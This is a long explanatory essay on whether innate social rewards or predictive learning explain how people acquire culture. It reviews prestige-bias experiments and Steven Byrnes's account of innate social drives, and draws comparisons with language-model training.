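# Whether Innate Rewards or Predictive Learning Explain How People Absorb Culture, with a Comparison to Language Models

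## The question and the two kinds of learning

Cultural learning is the acquisition of behaviour, skills, norms or tastes from other people, so that they persist in a group. Children pick up the grammar and accent of the people around them. Adults who change jobs pick up how their new colleagues dress, what they joke about and how long they take for lunch. Each generation can add to what the previous one learned. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020) gives the example of grass huts leading to brick buildings and eventually to skyscrapers. People copy some neighbours and ignore others, and researchers disagree about which mental processes determine what people copy and what makes them act on what they have learned.

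According to one group of explanations, copying, fitting in or winning admiration triggers a reward signal in the brain, and people repeat whatever triggers it. According to a rival group, people learn to predict what others like them do, and then do it. A simpler proposal falls between the two: the ordinary reward system that teaches an animal where to find food also teaches people whom to copy, with no special social reward. Language models, the programs behind chatbots, are a useful comparison because engineers train them with both methods in turn. The model first learns to predict text, and later training rewards it for answers that people prefer or that prove correct.

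### A newcomer at a reception

Suppose a newcomer to a country whose manners are unfamiliar is at a reception, waiting in line behind ten guests to greet the host. The first nine bow. The tenth, whom everyone in the room plainly admires, shakes the host's hand.

Greetings are a clear case because bowing and shaking hands work about equally well, and people have little reason to choose one over the other except that other people do it. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, list the handshake among norms whose content could easily have been different if history had gone differently.

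The scene raises three questions that are easy to confuse. The first is how the newcomer learns what the guests do. This takes both observation and inference, since the newcomer has to work out whether the bows follow a rule and whether the rule covers foreigners. The second is whom the newcomer copies. Theorists of culture commonly posit a conformity bias, a tendency to adopt what most people do, and a prestige bias, a tendency to copy people to whom others freely give attention and deference. Here the two biases would lead the newcomer to different greetings. The third is why the newcomer acts on any of this knowledge, since a person can know a country's greetings perfectly and still not use them.

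An influential model by Sripada and Stich, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, separates knowing a norm from acting on it. In the model, an acquisition mechanism picks up cues that a norm exists, infers its content and passes that content to an execution mechanism. The execution mechanism stores the norm, detects when it applies, and generates the motivation to comply with it and to punish people who do not. Sripada and Stich treat this motivation as intrinsic, meaning that people follow the norm for its own sake. Other theorists think it is instrumental, and that people comply to gain some benefit or avoid a reprimand. If nobody will praise, scold or expect anything, instrumental conformity should disappear, but intrinsic conformity should persist at least in part. It may not persist entirely, because a person can feel the pull of a tipping norm and still leave no tip.

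That division is still coarse. Westra and Andrews, in *A pluralistic framework for the psychology of norms*, cite a list of four motives for conforming. The newcomer might bow because the other guests seem to know what they are doing, because a bow will earn approval, because the others expect it, or because the newcomer believes bowing is right. The movement is the same in each case, so it doesn't show on its own which motive produced it. The gap extends to tastes and values. Rigoli (2025), in *Cultural Incentive Learning*, complains that the abundant research on values has neglected the psychological mechanisms by which culture shapes them.

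### Learning from reward and learning from observation

In reward learning, which computer scientists call reinforcement learning, the learner corrects errors in the reward it expects and so learns which actions or cues lead to reward. A reward signal here means a signal inside the learner that makes it more likely to repeat whatever led to the signal. Food and compliments are outside events that may or may not trigger the signal, depending on the learner.

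The simplest version of the learning rule is

V ← V + α(r − V)

where V is the value the learner currently places on an action, r is the strength of the reward signal that followed the action, and α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. Say the newcomer places a value of 0.2 on bowing, tries a bow, and the host beams, which sets off a reward signal of 1. The error is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. With a learning rate of 0.1 the new value is 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.28, and the newcomer becomes a little more inclined to bow next time. Had the host looked away and no reward signal followed, the value would have slipped to 0.18. Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's standard textbook, build much more elaborate methods on updates of this form. In many of these the learner also counts the value of what comes next, so that a cue which reliably comes before a reward gains value of its own.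 That refinement matters for the dispute, because a smile might become valuable in just this way, without any inborn liking for smiles.

The rule also doesn't explain how the newcomer at the reception could value bowing. The newcomer has never bowed here, so there has been no reward from which to learn V. A reward theorist has to explain that value another way, perhaps by an inborn response to the thought of the admired guest's approval, or by a childhood in which doing as others did was usually rewarded.

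Predictive learning means learning to anticipate observations, by correcting errors about what one sees or hears, whether or not it is rewarding. What it builds is a world model, the learner's internal model of how things and people behave. A standard measure of how badly the learner did on a given occasion is the loss

−log p(observation)

where p(observation) is the probability that the learner had given to what then happened. Suppose the newcomer starts out ignorant and gives a bow from the next guest a probability of 0.5. The guest bows. The loss is −log 0.5, or about 0.69 in natural logarithms. Learning consists in adjusting the model so that it would have expected the bow more strongly. If the adjustment raises the probability to 0.6, the same sight next time will produce a loss of 0.51. Confident mistakes cost far more: a newcomer who had put the chance of a handshake at 0.1, and then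 saw one, would incur a loss of 2.30.

The two kinds of learning differ in how much each experience can teach. Steven Byrnes, who writes on the brain and on AI modelled after it, compares them in *Is RL involved in sensory processing?* to two ways of marking a school essay. A teacher who writes "bad; use shorter paragraphs" has told the pupil which way to improve, whereas a teacher who writes only "bad" has left the pupil to guess. An observation corrects the learner in the first manner, because it shows what should have been expected. A reward is a single number. Byrnes also gives a reason why perception ought not to learn from reward at all, or not directly: a learner whose eyesight improved its reward would come to see whatever it liked seeing, and our newcomer would find an approving smile on every face. (He has since warned readers not to assume that he still endorses everything in that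 essay, and his commenters disputed parts of it.)

### Two errors with one name

Both fields say that "prediction error" drives learning, but the shared name causes confusion because the errors are different. In reward learning, the error is r − V, the reward received minus the reward expected. In predictive learning, it is the mismatch between what learners expected to observe and what they observed. If a newcomer expects a guest to bow and the guest holds out a hand instead, the error about the observation is large, but the error about reward may be zero.

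den Ouden, Kok and de Lange (2012), in *How Prediction Errors Shape Perception, Attention, and Motivation*, put the difference in terms of sign. A sight or sound can be more or less surprising, but as a matter of perception it cannot be better or worse than expected, so the error has a size and no sign. A reward error has both. The best-known evidence for signed errors comes from recordings that Wolfram Schultz and colleagues made in macaques, from neurons in the midbrain that release dopamine. These neurons fired more when an outcome beat expectations, kept their usual rate when it matched them, and fell silent when an expected reward failed to arrive. For unsigned errors a good example comes from hearing. If a listener has come to expect a series of rising tones, two identical tones in a row produce a larger response over the sensory areas of the brain, although a repeated tone is neither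 good news nor bad.

The two kinds of error correspond only approximately to separate parts of the brain. Den Ouden and colleagues point to dopamine neurons that respond to unexpected events whether they are pleasant or unpleasant, and to areas of the cortex that carry signed errors. A brain scan that detects a prediction error when someone finds that he disagrees with a group therefore supports neither theory of copying until the experimenters have shown which kind of error it was.

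### What a perfect predictor lacks

After a hundred receptions, the newcomer's world model assigns a probability of practically 1 to each of the nine bowing and to the tenth shaking hands, so the loss falls to practically zero. Predictive learning can't teach the newcomer anything more about the guests, but the host has just turned to the newcomer, who now has to respond.

The model gives the newcomer no reason to prefer either greeting, even if the newcomer also predicts their own behaviour. The loss is zero whether they predict a bow and bow, predict a handshake and shake hands, or predict standing still and stand still. The same is true of any other action the newcomer correctly predicts.

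Byrnes makes a parallel point in *Foom & Doom 2* with the example of Ahmed, who stands in a queue and gets ice cream after a few minutes. An onlooker learns many facts about Ahmed and the queue, but these facts don't make the onlooker want to join unless the onlooker already likes ice cream or already wants to do what others do. Byrnes thinks that wanting to join also requires reward, and that in most people part of this reward is innate and social.

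Leibo and colleagues instead propose that a person predicts what someone like himself would do in the situation, and that this prediction directly becomes his action. This answer is coherent, but it adds a rule, "do what you predict a person like you would do", that the loss function does not contain. The rule also brings back the question of whom to copy, because the newcomer will bow if he sees himself as an ordinary guest but hold out a hand if he sees himself as the same sort of person as the admired guest.

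The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions predictive accounts in which departures from a norm feel bad because they disrupt the expected course of events. That feeling would give a newcomer a motive to conform. But a bad feeling that makes people less likely to repeat what caused it functions as a negative reward signal, so a theory that relies on one is closer to the innate-reward view.

### One learner can have both

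A mind could both predict and seek reward. Researchers on reinforcement learning distinguish a model-free learner, which records how well each action has turned out, from a model-based learner, which builds a model of what leads to what and searches it for a good course of action. In *States versus Rewards*, Gläscher, Daw and colleagues (2010) scanned people's brains during a task of several steps, looking for one signal of errors in predicting reward and another of errors in predicting which situation would come next. They reported "dissociable" signals for the two kinds of learning.

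Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011), in *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors*, then designed a task in which the two kinds of learner would choose differently, and found that people's choices showed signs of both. Activity in the ventral striatum, a deep brain region important in reward learning, also reflected both kinds of prediction, in about the proportions that best explained each person's choices. The researchers had expected a purely model-free signal there. Neither experiment was about copying, but they do establish that evidence for a world model is not evidence against reward, or vice versa.

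The two kinds of learning depend on each other. Byrnes describes the brain as a reward learner whose world model learns from prediction. *Is RL involved in sensory processing?* gives his example of opening a school report and finding top marks. The marks feel good only to someone who has learned to read, and that learning happens in the world model. Admiration is surely similar, since a newcomer has to understand an admiring remark in a foreign language before it can please them.

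Leibo and colleagues accept that incentives affect behaviour, but claim that predictive pattern completion can explain those effects more simply, without basing the theory on a reward number. Predictive pattern completion is their name for acting by filling in what a person like oneself would do. On this view, weighing up options and picking the best is another practice that people learn and apply where it seems appropriate.

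The dispute is over whether reward or prediction decides what people copy. Two newcomers might predict every guest's greeting equally well, though one admires the tenth guest and the other cannot stand him. A reward theorist expects them to greet the host differently. A prediction theorist expects the same greeting from both, unless the admirer also sees himself as a different sort of person. This exception is broad because admiring someone is hard to separate from wishing to be that kind of person, which is one reason the experiments on this question are difficult to interpret.

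### Reward or prediction, innate or learned

Whether reward or prediction drives copying is a separate question from whether the social part of the machinery is innate or learned, though the two are often confused. Nobody in this debate thinks that bowing is innate, but there might be an innate social reward, meaning a reward signal that social events, such as winning someone's admiration, can set off through circuits that do not depend on learning. Everything else about the greeting, including who counts as admirable, could still come from experience.

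Crossing the two contrasts gives four positions.

| | The pull towards other people is innate | The pull towards other people is learned |
|---|---|---|
| Reward decides what people copy | Innate social rewards: admiration or fitting in feels good from the start | Ordinary reward learning: copying gains value because it has led to food, safety, help or other rewards |
| Prediction decides what people copy | Pattern completion, with an inborn tilt towards certain models | Pattern completion, with the tilt picked up from experience |

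Byrnes belongs in the top left cell. The simpler proposal, with no special social reward, belongs in the top right. Leibo and colleagues occupy the whole bottom row, because they start from an adult who already has a culture and explicitly take no position on how nature and nurture produced that adult. Evidence for inborn social tendencies therefore doesn't count against their theory, and the theory doesn't claim that everything social is learned.

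Some well-known theories do not fit in a single cell of the table. Sripada and Stich's two mechanisms are innate and so belong in the left-hand column, but their model leaves open whether the motivation these mechanisms produce comes from a reward signal or is a distinct kind of motivation. Celia Heyes, a psychologist whose view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes, thinks that people acquire specialised mechanisms for reasoning about norms much as they learn to read, through general-purpose learning from a culture that has already developed them. A mechanism can therefore be dedicated to social life without being inborn. Westra and Andrews doubt that one mechanism lies behind all norms. They expect the mixture to vary from norm to norm and from person to person, in which case the nine guests who bow may not all be bowing for the same reason.

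## Whom people copy, and how strong the evidence is

The newcomer at the reception can copy the nine guests who bow or the one guest whom everyone admires. *The evolution of prestige* (Henrich and Gil-White, 2001) gives the best-known argument for copying the admired guest. It argues that people defer to someone who has no power to hurt them because deference gives them a chance to learn from that person.

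### Deference as a payment for learning

Some people hunt better than others, and a learner who copies the best hunter will eat better than one who copies a hunter at random. According to this argument, natural selection therefore favoured people who could tell roughly who was skilled and copied them.

A learner has to spend time close to a skilled hunter to copy him, because his success depends on so many things. *Prestige-biased social learning* (Jiménez and Mesoudi, 2019), a review of the theory and its tests, repeats Henrich and Gil-White's list of what a hunter has to do: make good bows, aim, track and approach prey, sleep well, and eat a diet that keeps his eyesight sharp. The hunter can refuse company, so in return for access, learners show him respect, give him unsolicited help and excuse him from duties that bind everyone else.

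Newcomers can see who receives this deference. Judging hunters by their results is slow, since even the best can go a long time without a large kill. A novice can skip most of that work by copying the people whom others watch and help, a shortcut called prestige bias. Henrich and Gil-White add that nobody can be sure which of a hunter's habits make him successful, so they expect learners to copy him broadly, including the occasional useless charm or tattoo.

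The theory therefore holds that people defer to those they want to learn from, and that they use other people's deference to decide whom to copy. Nearly all the experiments concern the second disposition. For the first, Jiménez and Mesoudi describe a study by van der Vegt and colleagues of students doing research projects in groups of four. Students who rated their own expertise as low were more committed to the members they saw as experts, and helped them more. That fits the theory, although the study was not designed to test it. Jiménez and Mesoudi also raise a difficulty. If many people already defer to the same hunter, one more admirer is unlikely to be taught, so deferring may not be worthwhile.

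Skilled people also need a reason to let others learn from them. *From information free riding to information sharing* (2025) describes this as a dilemma of cooperation. People who copy an innovation avoid the work of developing it, and innovators may respond by keeping their knowledge to themselves, which stops others from building on it. Deference from learners could be one incentive for experts to share.

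### Prestige, dominance and other guides

People can gain high rank through dominance or prestige. Dominant people get their way by threatening to harm others, who submit out of fear and keep their distance when they can. People defer to a prestigious person voluntarily, and seek that person out to stay close and watch. Henrich and Gil-White think most human hierarchies mix the two, and that prestige is probably unique to humans because it requires accurate copying. Jiménez and Mesoudi cite a 2010 study of chimpanzees by Horner and colleagues among the evidence for prestige in other animals. Such evidence is hard to interpret because chimpanzees have dominance hierarchies, so an experimenter has to show that they follow an animal to learn from her and not because she is dominant.

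Prestige is also only one of several cues people use to decide whom to copy. Chudek, Heller and colleagues (2012), in *Prestige-biased cultural learning*, distinguish it from skill bias, in which learners judge competence directly, and success bias, in which they rely on signs of success such as wealth or bigger yams. In laboratory experiments, the sign of success is usually a score. Learners may also favour people who resemble them in sex, dialect or taste.

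Conformist bias is the tendency to adopt the common behaviour disproportionately often, which is a stricter meaning than everyday conformity. Suppose nine guests bow and one shakes hands. A newcomer who copies a guest at random will bow with probability 0.9, so only a newcomer who bows with a higher probability than that has a conformist bias.

### Children who saw whom other people watched

Chudek and colleagues tested whether young children use other people's attention as a cue for whom to copy, even when those people show no approval. In their first experiment, 23 children, most of them about four years old, watched a video of two adults playing with a toy in different ways. Two bystanders stood between the adults and looked at only one of them for ten seconds. In further clips, each adult appeared alone and showed a preference. In some, one adult played with a new toy using coloured balls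 and the other used blocks. In others, one drank blue water and made a disgusted face at yellow water, while the other did the reverse. The child then faced the same choice.

The odds of a child copying an adult were 2.37 times greater if the bystanders had watched her rather than the other adult (95% confidence interval 1.22 to 4.58). The odds ratio was 4.09 for food and drink together and 8.25 for the new toy alone, but with only 23 children, the toy estimate is very imprecise (1.15 to 59). When the two adults used the same invented word for different objects, the children showed no preference for the watched adult's usage.

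A second experiment, with 48 children, varied what the adults were doing when the bystanders watched. Some children saw bystanders watch one woman draw and build things, and others saw them watch her choose food and drink. When the later test was in the same area, the children followed the watched woman about 69% of the time. In the other area they followed her about 52% of the time, which is close to chance.

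The researchers also express the 69% as odds "almost five times greater", which sounds like a much larger effect. Choosing one woman 69% of the time means odds of about 2.2 for her and 0.45 for the other woman, and 2.2 is nearly five times 0.45. By the same arithmetic, the first experiment's figure of 2.37 means that the children followed the watched adult about six times in ten. Ten seconds of other people's gaze influenced these children, but they still made the other choice quite often.

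Chudek and colleagues finished by asking the 48 children whom the bystanders had been looking at. Only 22 picked one of the women, and 12 of those were right. The children also showed no preference for the watched woman as a playmate, so the cue affected what they copied without making them like her more, at least as measured by that question. The bystanders who looked at one woman also turned away from the other, and the experimenters acknowledge that the children may have been avoiding the ignored woman rather than favoring the watched one.

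### Adults who could see whom others had copied

Atkisson, O'Brien and Mesoudi (2012), in *Adult learners in a novel environment use prestige-biased social learning*, had adults design arrowheads on a computer for three seasons of virtual hunting. As Jiménez and Mesoudi describe it, participants could improve a design by trial and error or copy an arrowhead from a set, and they could see how long other people had looked at each one. They tended to copy the arrowheads that others had looked at longer. In the third season they could also see how well each arrowhead scored. According to the theory, they should then have ignored the viewing times and used the scores, but they used both about equally, even though viewing times were unrelated to success. Jiménez and Mesoudi suggest that two seasons with only viewing times to go by may have trained people to rely on them.

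In *The emergence and adaptive use of prestige in an online social learning task*, Brand, Heap and colleagues (2020) ran a live quiz with 269 adults in 30 groups, without the made-up figures or the training. Each question had two possible answers, and players could either answer it or press a button to copy another player's answer. The prestige cue was a true count of how often the group had copied each player during the first 40 questions.

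In ten control groups, players saw only random identity numbers during those 40 questions, so the counts didn't indicate who was good at the quiz. In the other 20 groups, players had seen each other's scores, so the counts were informative. For the last 60 questions, players who wanted to copy could choose which information to see. Half of the 20 informed groups could choose between the counts and the identity numbers, and the other half between the counts and the scores.

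Players in the informed groups who looked up the counts chose the most-copied person available about 98% of the time. They clearly preferred informative counts to identity numbers, and when they could see scores, they preferred the scores. Henrich and Gil-White had predicted this pattern, but it did not appear in the arrowhead experiment. An earlier pilot in Finland, which used a puzzle about hidden patterns, gave similar results. When players in the pilot had to pay for information about success, they relied on copying counts as much as when the counts were the only information they had.

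The quiz gives weaker evidence that people ignore a worthless cue. Brand and colleagues report no strong evidence that the control groups preferred the counts. But their estimate for those groups converts to about an 83% chance of choosing the counts, with an interval from roughly 45% to 97%. The estimate is about 96% where the counts were informative. Players may well have preferred the counts in both cases.

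The cue did not reliably improve scores either. Groups with informative counts and identity numbers averaged 69.7% and control groups averaged 66.9%, but the difference is too uncertain to count as a gain. Many players rarely copied, and 68 of the 225 who finished never did, although in the informed groups those who copied more tended to score higher. Deference can lead newcomers to skilled people only if somebody has already recognised the skill. The three best players in the experiment were in control groups, where nobody could see how well they were doing, and others copied them only two, three and five times.

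### Respect and skill in small societies

Outside the laboratory, researchers have mostly asked whether respected people are skilled, because copying them would be a poor strategy if they weren't. Jiménez and Mesoudi compare several of these studies, and the results depend heavily on how each team measured prestige.

Two of the studies took place among the Tsimane of the Bolivian Amazon. Reyes-García and colleagues asked people to name the important men in their village and say why they were important, and 72% of the nominations went to men with formal positions. When the researchers counted only nominations for personal qualities, they found no significant link between a man's prestige and his age or knowledge of medicinal plants. Von Rueden and colleagues measured respect and found that the best hunters received much more of it. But schooling and fluency in Spanish, not hunting skill, predicted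 who had influence in settling community disputes. One explanation is that villagers still respected people for skills the village had valued in the past, but had come to give influence to people with skills that were useful now.

The clearest result comes from the Hadza, hunter-gatherers in Tanzania. Stibbard-Hawkes and colleagues had people rank photographs of hunters and then tested the hunters. The highly ranked hunters aimed better, could pull a stronger bow and knew more animal calls, but did not have better eyesight. Studies in Fiji by Henrich and others also linked prestige to knowledge, but they relied on villagers' opinions of who was knowledgeable. People respect those they believe to be skilled, so these opinions cannot show whether the people they respect are in fact skilled.

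A correlation between respect and skill doesn't show that people copy those they respect. Garfield and colleagues examined more than 1,000 ethnographic texts about leadership in 60 cultures. They found support for the link between prestige and knowledge but little evidence that people preferentially copied prestigious individuals. This may be because earlier anthropologists weren't interested in who copied whom.

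Some direct evidence on learning comes from Fiji, where pregnant and breastfeeding women avoid certain sea creatures that can carry dangerous toxins. Younger women learned mostly from mothers, grandmothers and mothers-in-law, but almost a quarter of the women said they had learned taboos from "wise women" with a reputation for knowledge of medicine and childbirth. Learning from these prestigious women seems to have supplemented what families taught. Learning from a respected stranger takes more effort than asking one's mother, and it is worth the effort only if the stranger knows something the mother doesn't.

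### Copying outside a person's field

The claim that people copy prestigious individuals beyond their expertise, perhaps the most striking part of the theory, has little experimental support. The 69% and 52% in Chudek and colleagues' second experiment are evidence against it, at least for preschool children. Brand and Mesoudi found similar evidence in volunteer groups in Cornwall, such as chess and rowing clubs. When each group chose a member to play a bonus round of a quiz, it tended to choose the best scorer rather than the member it most respected.

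Chellappoo (2020), in *Rethinking prestige bias*, points out that celebrities, the usual counterexample, fit the theory of prestige bias badly. Many people copy the clothes of the American football player Odell Beckham Jr. without trying to learn football from him. According to Henrich and Gil-White, learners copy broadly because they hope to pick up the habits behind a person's success, but someone who copies only Beckham's clothes leaves out the habits most likely to explain his. So prestige bias in its original form does not obviously explain the influence celebrities have.

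Prestige also has little effect on some judgements that people can make for themselves. Acerbi and Tehrani attached the same quotations either to famous people, such as Vincent van Gogh, or to invented names. Readers liked them equally well either way, and the quotation itself predicted how much they liked it. Verpooten and Dewitte told some viewers that a set of portraits belonged to the Museum of Modern Art in New York. The label made art experts appreciate the pictures more but had little influence on laypeople. If people used prestige only to make up for ignorance, the label should have influenced laypeople more than experts. Jiménez and Mesoudi suggest that people rely on prestige when a task is difficult and matters to them, and judging the portraits may have been more like that for the experts. They also caution that liking a picture is not the same as learning from someone.

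### Avoiding what disliked people do

People sometimes drop a word or a style of dress because someone they dislike has taken it up. The experiments on prestige barely test this. The ignored woman in Chudek and colleagues' experiment had done nothing to make children dislike her. A study by Fusaro and Harris, which they discuss, comes closer. Bystanders nodded and smiled at one adult's name for an object and shook their heads at another's. Four-year-olds then preferred to learn from the adult who had met with approval, even after the bystanders had left. But the children had to choose between the two adults, so their preference for one doesn't show that they were avoiding the other. To demonstrate avoidance, an experimenter would need to compare a disliked person with a neutral one, and check whether seeing the disliked person choose something makes children less likely to choose it than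 if they had seen nobody choose it.

### What the review and its critic dispute

Jiménez and Mesoudi conclude that the evidence up to early 2019 gives "mixed support" to prestige-biased learning in both adults and children. They accept that it happens in some contexts, and they expect more of it where a task is hard and important to the learner, where skill varies widely within the group, and where prestige correlates with success.

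Chellappoo thinks that these qualifications undermine the theory. Her alternative is that people use ordinary reasoning about their goals to choose whom to learn from. She imagines a pregnant woman in Cambridge who wants to know what not to eat and asks her mother, her doctor and the health service's website because she has good reasons to trust them. Chellappoo argues that the Fijian women may be doing the same. If people use prestige only when it is informative, and can explain why, then a special bias adds nothing to the everyday explanation. The theory would be distinctive only if people copied prestigious individuals more than their own goals and reasons would lead them to.

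Brand and colleagues regard the flexible use of copying counts in the quiz as confirmation of Henrich and Gil-White's theory, because the theory treats prestige as a stand-in for success. Chellappoo's argument implies that sensible people trying to win $20 would show the same flexibility. The experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations, since both predict that players will use the counts when they have no better information.

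Chellappoo also objects to the way experimenters define prestige. In ordinary speech, prestige involves high status and acknowledged achievement, and a person can have it without many imitators. Many people revere Stephen Hawking, for example, but few try to do his kind of physics. In the laboratory, a prestigious person is just someone whom others have watched. She compares this to defining depression as low serotonin and then claiming to test whether the two are connected. Chudek and colleagues had anticipated part of this complaint, warning that they used "prestige bias" as a technical term for following other learners' attention. That is a fair defence of their experiment, but it also means that the findings cannot simply be extended to people with prestige in the ordinary sense, such as film stars and village elders.

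Chellappoo accepts that two kinds of evidence would favour a bias over deliberate choice. One is the copying of pointless actions. In McGuigan's study, five-year-olds watched an adult get a sticker out of a transparent box using some useless steps, such as removing a bolt. The children copied more of the useless steps from their head teacher than from a researcher they knew slightly or from a stranger, but a head teacher also has authority over them. When Chudek and colleagues tested the same idea in 2016 with unfamiliar adults, children aged two to seven copied useless steps just as readily from an adult whom others had ignored as from one whom others had paid attention to.

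The other kind of evidence is influence that people do not notice. The children who could not say whom the bystanders had watched give the theory some support, because it is hard to see how they could have reasoned from a fact they didn't know. But they might have noticed it at the time and forgotten it by the end, and children of three and four are not good at reporting their reasons. The evidence that young children follow other people's attention is stronger than the evidence for any explanation of why they do it.

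### Findings that an explanation has to fit

- Young children tend to copy a person after seeing others watch her, even when they cannot say whom the others watched and do not prefer her as a playmate.
- This influence is moderate, and in the one experiment that tested its reach it did not carry over from tools to food or from food to tools.
- Adults use other people's copying as a guide when they cannot see who is successful. When they can, they switched to scores in one experiment and kept using both in another.
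- Prestige matters less, or not at all, for some things that people can judge for themselves, but experts can be more susceptible to it than laypeople.
- Respect follows skill in some communities and can outlast the usefulness of the skill.
- Celebrities influence tastes that have little to do with their achievements.
- Many people copy rarely, even when copying would raise their score.

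## The case for innate social rewards

Steven Byrnes thinks people copy those they admire because evolution built the brain to find other people's good opinion rewarding. Byrnes trained as a physicist and came to the subject from AI safety, hoping that an account of human kindness would help programmers build something like it into future machines. He set out the theory in a series of online essays and calls much of it speculative.

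### A part that learns and a part that rewards

Byrnes divides the brain into a learning part and an innate part. The learning part includes the cortex, the striatum and the amygdala, and it builds its knowledge of the world from experience. The innate part, which he calls the Steering Subsystem, consists mainly of the hypothalamus and the brainstem. Genes specify its wiring, and it issues reward signals that make eating when hungry good and pain bad. He guesses that there are dozens of such innate drives.

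Byrnes's *Social drives 1* (2025) distinguishes these drives from desires. A drive is a circuit that sends out reward signals, while a desire is a learned concept that seems worth pursuing for its own sake because it was active just before a reward. World peace and a nap are both desires in this sense. A desire lasts only while it keeps predicting reward, so a learned liking for fitting in should fade once fitting in stops leading to reward.

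Innate social rewards are harder to explain than innate food rewards. If someone tells the newcomer that the host found them charming, the news is good only because of what the words mean. Each brain learns meanings for itself and stores them in its own way, so genes can't specify in advance where the concept "the host likes me" will be stored. Byrnes calls this the symbol grounding problem, and his *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024) proposes a solution.

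Byrnes's simplest example is fear of spiders. The brainstem has a crude detector that triggers alarm at skittering shapes. Learning circuits associate the alarm with what the person was thinking about at the time, and later they can trigger it themselves, for instance when someone tells the person there is a spider behind them. He thinks innate detectors for faces, voices and gaits work the same way, and together switch on a signal that roughly means "I am thinking of another person".

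When that signal comes on, the brain briefly stops attending to its own bodily feelings. The cortex is occupied with the other person, so any feeling it represents is probably the other person's. A circuit that has learned to recognise the person's own pleasure now responds to someone else's. The innate part of the brain can then use one fact about the other person, which is whether they seem pleased or displeased.

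### Four rewards from one circuit

What the brain does with that fact depends on whether it has classed the other person as a friend or an enemy, and on how important the encounter feels. Byrnes ties importance to physiological arousal, the jolt of alertness that comes with meeting someone who matters. A rough formula for the circuit he draws is

reward ≈ a × f × p

where a is arousal, f runs from −1 for an enemy to +1 for a friend, and p is how pleased the other person seems, with negative values for displeasure. Take a moderately pleased friend, with f = 0.8 and p = 0.5. If the friend is also important, with a = 0.9, the reward is 0.36. If the friend hardly matters, with a = 0.2, it is 0.08. The same pleasure in an important enemy, with f = −0.8, gives −0.36. The formula leaves out some of what Byrnes proposes, including that very high arousal can feel bad by itself.

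He gets four social rewards by adding a second distinction, which is whether the other person is thinking about me at the time.

| | The other person is not thinking about me | The other person is thinking about me |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy Reward: I want them to be happy | Approval Reward: I want them to like me and what I do |
| Enemy | Schadenfreude Reward: I want them to suffer | Provocation Reward: I want to pick a fight |

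The second distinction needs no extra circuit. People respond most strongly to someone who makes eye contact, turns to face them or says "hey", and at those moments that person is nearly always thinking about them. So a circuit that rewards people when others are pleased will often reward them when others are pleased with them. Byrnes finds it elegant that a single circuit could explain so much, but he admits there was no particular reason to expect one rather than several.

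Byrnes used to think that a compliment is rewarding in proportion to how much one admires the person who gives it, but he now thinks it depends on how high the stakes of the encounter feel. A compliment from a boss one only mildly likes can be exciting, whereas Byrnes's nine-year-old, who badly wanted to impress his parents, barely cared that a four-year-old idolised him. This change weakens the connection with prestige as Henrich and Gil-White describe it, because power or physical height can also raise the stakes.

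### How approval could produce norm-following

Approval Reward could explain how the newcomer values a bow they have never made, which reward learning alone could not. Byrnes writes in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* (2025) that Approval Reward fires most strongly when two people are paying attention to each other. If the newcomer has had many such encounters, in which a friend looked pleased and the newcomer felt good, their world model has learned what pleases people, including that those who think a bow is proper enjoy seeing one. The thought of bowing then brings with it the thought of a pleased onlooker, which immediately triggers a little reward, so the bow seems attractive before anyone has rewarded it.

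With enough repetition, this would make people want to live in ways that their friends and idols consider good. Byrnes stresses that people are selective about whom they copy. Thirteen-year-olds take their norms from seventeen-year-olds, and ignore or openly flout those of forty-year-olds. He thinks that most self-described rebels also follow norms, which they got from film characters, historical figures or a circle that admires authenticity. The reward doesn't require an existing norm, since someone who invents a new style of dress also hopes that friends will like it.

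### Pride when nobody is watching

People also follow norms in private, where no one is there to reward them with a smile. Byrnes uses the spider example again to explain this. If the brain penalised a spider only while it was visible, closing one's eyes would bring relief, and the learner would soon conclude that unseen spiders are harmless. For the fear to last, the reward system itself has to respond to the thought of a spider nearby. If it responds in the same way to the thought of other people's feelings, a person can get Approval Reward by imagining how a friend would react. In Byrnes's example, someone realises an hour later that a confusing remark from an important person was a compliment, and the thought alone brings pleasure at that moment.

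He identifies this self-administered reward with pride. People whose friends like baggy jeans enjoy wearing them even when alone, because they faintly imagine their friends watching. He wouldn't be surprised if some people did this 10,000 times a day, mostly without noticing, though the number is a guess. He also thinks this reward affects what people regard as their real selves. Someone who likes both reading in bed and solitary walks, and whose friends admire walkers, will tend to see walking as what they truly want and reading in bed as a bad habit.

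If private pride derives from real approval, it might fade in someone who was certain that nobody would ever find out what they had done. Byrnes's *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026) debates this in a dialogue between a pessimist and an optimist. The pessimist points out that when Byrnes feels tempted to lie, he pictures getting caught, which suggests that his honesty depends on at least a slim chance of exposure. The optimist replies that Byrnes dreads exposure even when the other person wouldn't mind the lie, yet will happily annoy people by disagreeing with them in public when he is sure he is right. The optimist infers that Byrnes must care about being honest and correct as well as about other people's reactions. Byrnes concludes that this robust kind of pride exists but does not develop automatically.

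The same essay describes two ways in which someone called Bob might become a proud wine connoisseur. In the "person-first" way, Bob takes up wine because people he admires love it. In the "desire-first" way, Bob starts out loving the taste, so he warms to others who share his enthusiasm, and their imagined approval makes him proud of it. Only the first is a clear case of cultural learning, but an observer who met Bob later could easily think he had copied the others in the second case too.

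### Status-seeking

Approval Reward should also make people want others to like and admire them in general, and so seek prestige. Some writers treat prestige as the hidden aim of nearly everything people do. On that theory, someone who brings Zoe good news wants her future esteem. Byrnes thinks the messenger mostly enjoys the thought of Zoe being happy with them now, and gains esteem as a side effect. He concedes that the two accounts predict roughly the same behaviour.

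An essay called *Evolution did a surprising good job at aligning humans...to social status* points out that the desire for status persists across very different cultures. The marks of status vary enormously, and people pursue them through decades-long careers that had no counterpart when humans evolved. They even seek prestige on internet forums, where they never see each other's faces. Byrnes replied that the reward has to start with in-person meetings and then spreads to situations with a similar meaning. That would explain how a fixed circuit can come to reward any local standard of status. But the essay also mentions the possibility that "status" is just a name for whatever people turn out to pursue, in which case its persistence needs no special explanation.

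### Two routes to imitation

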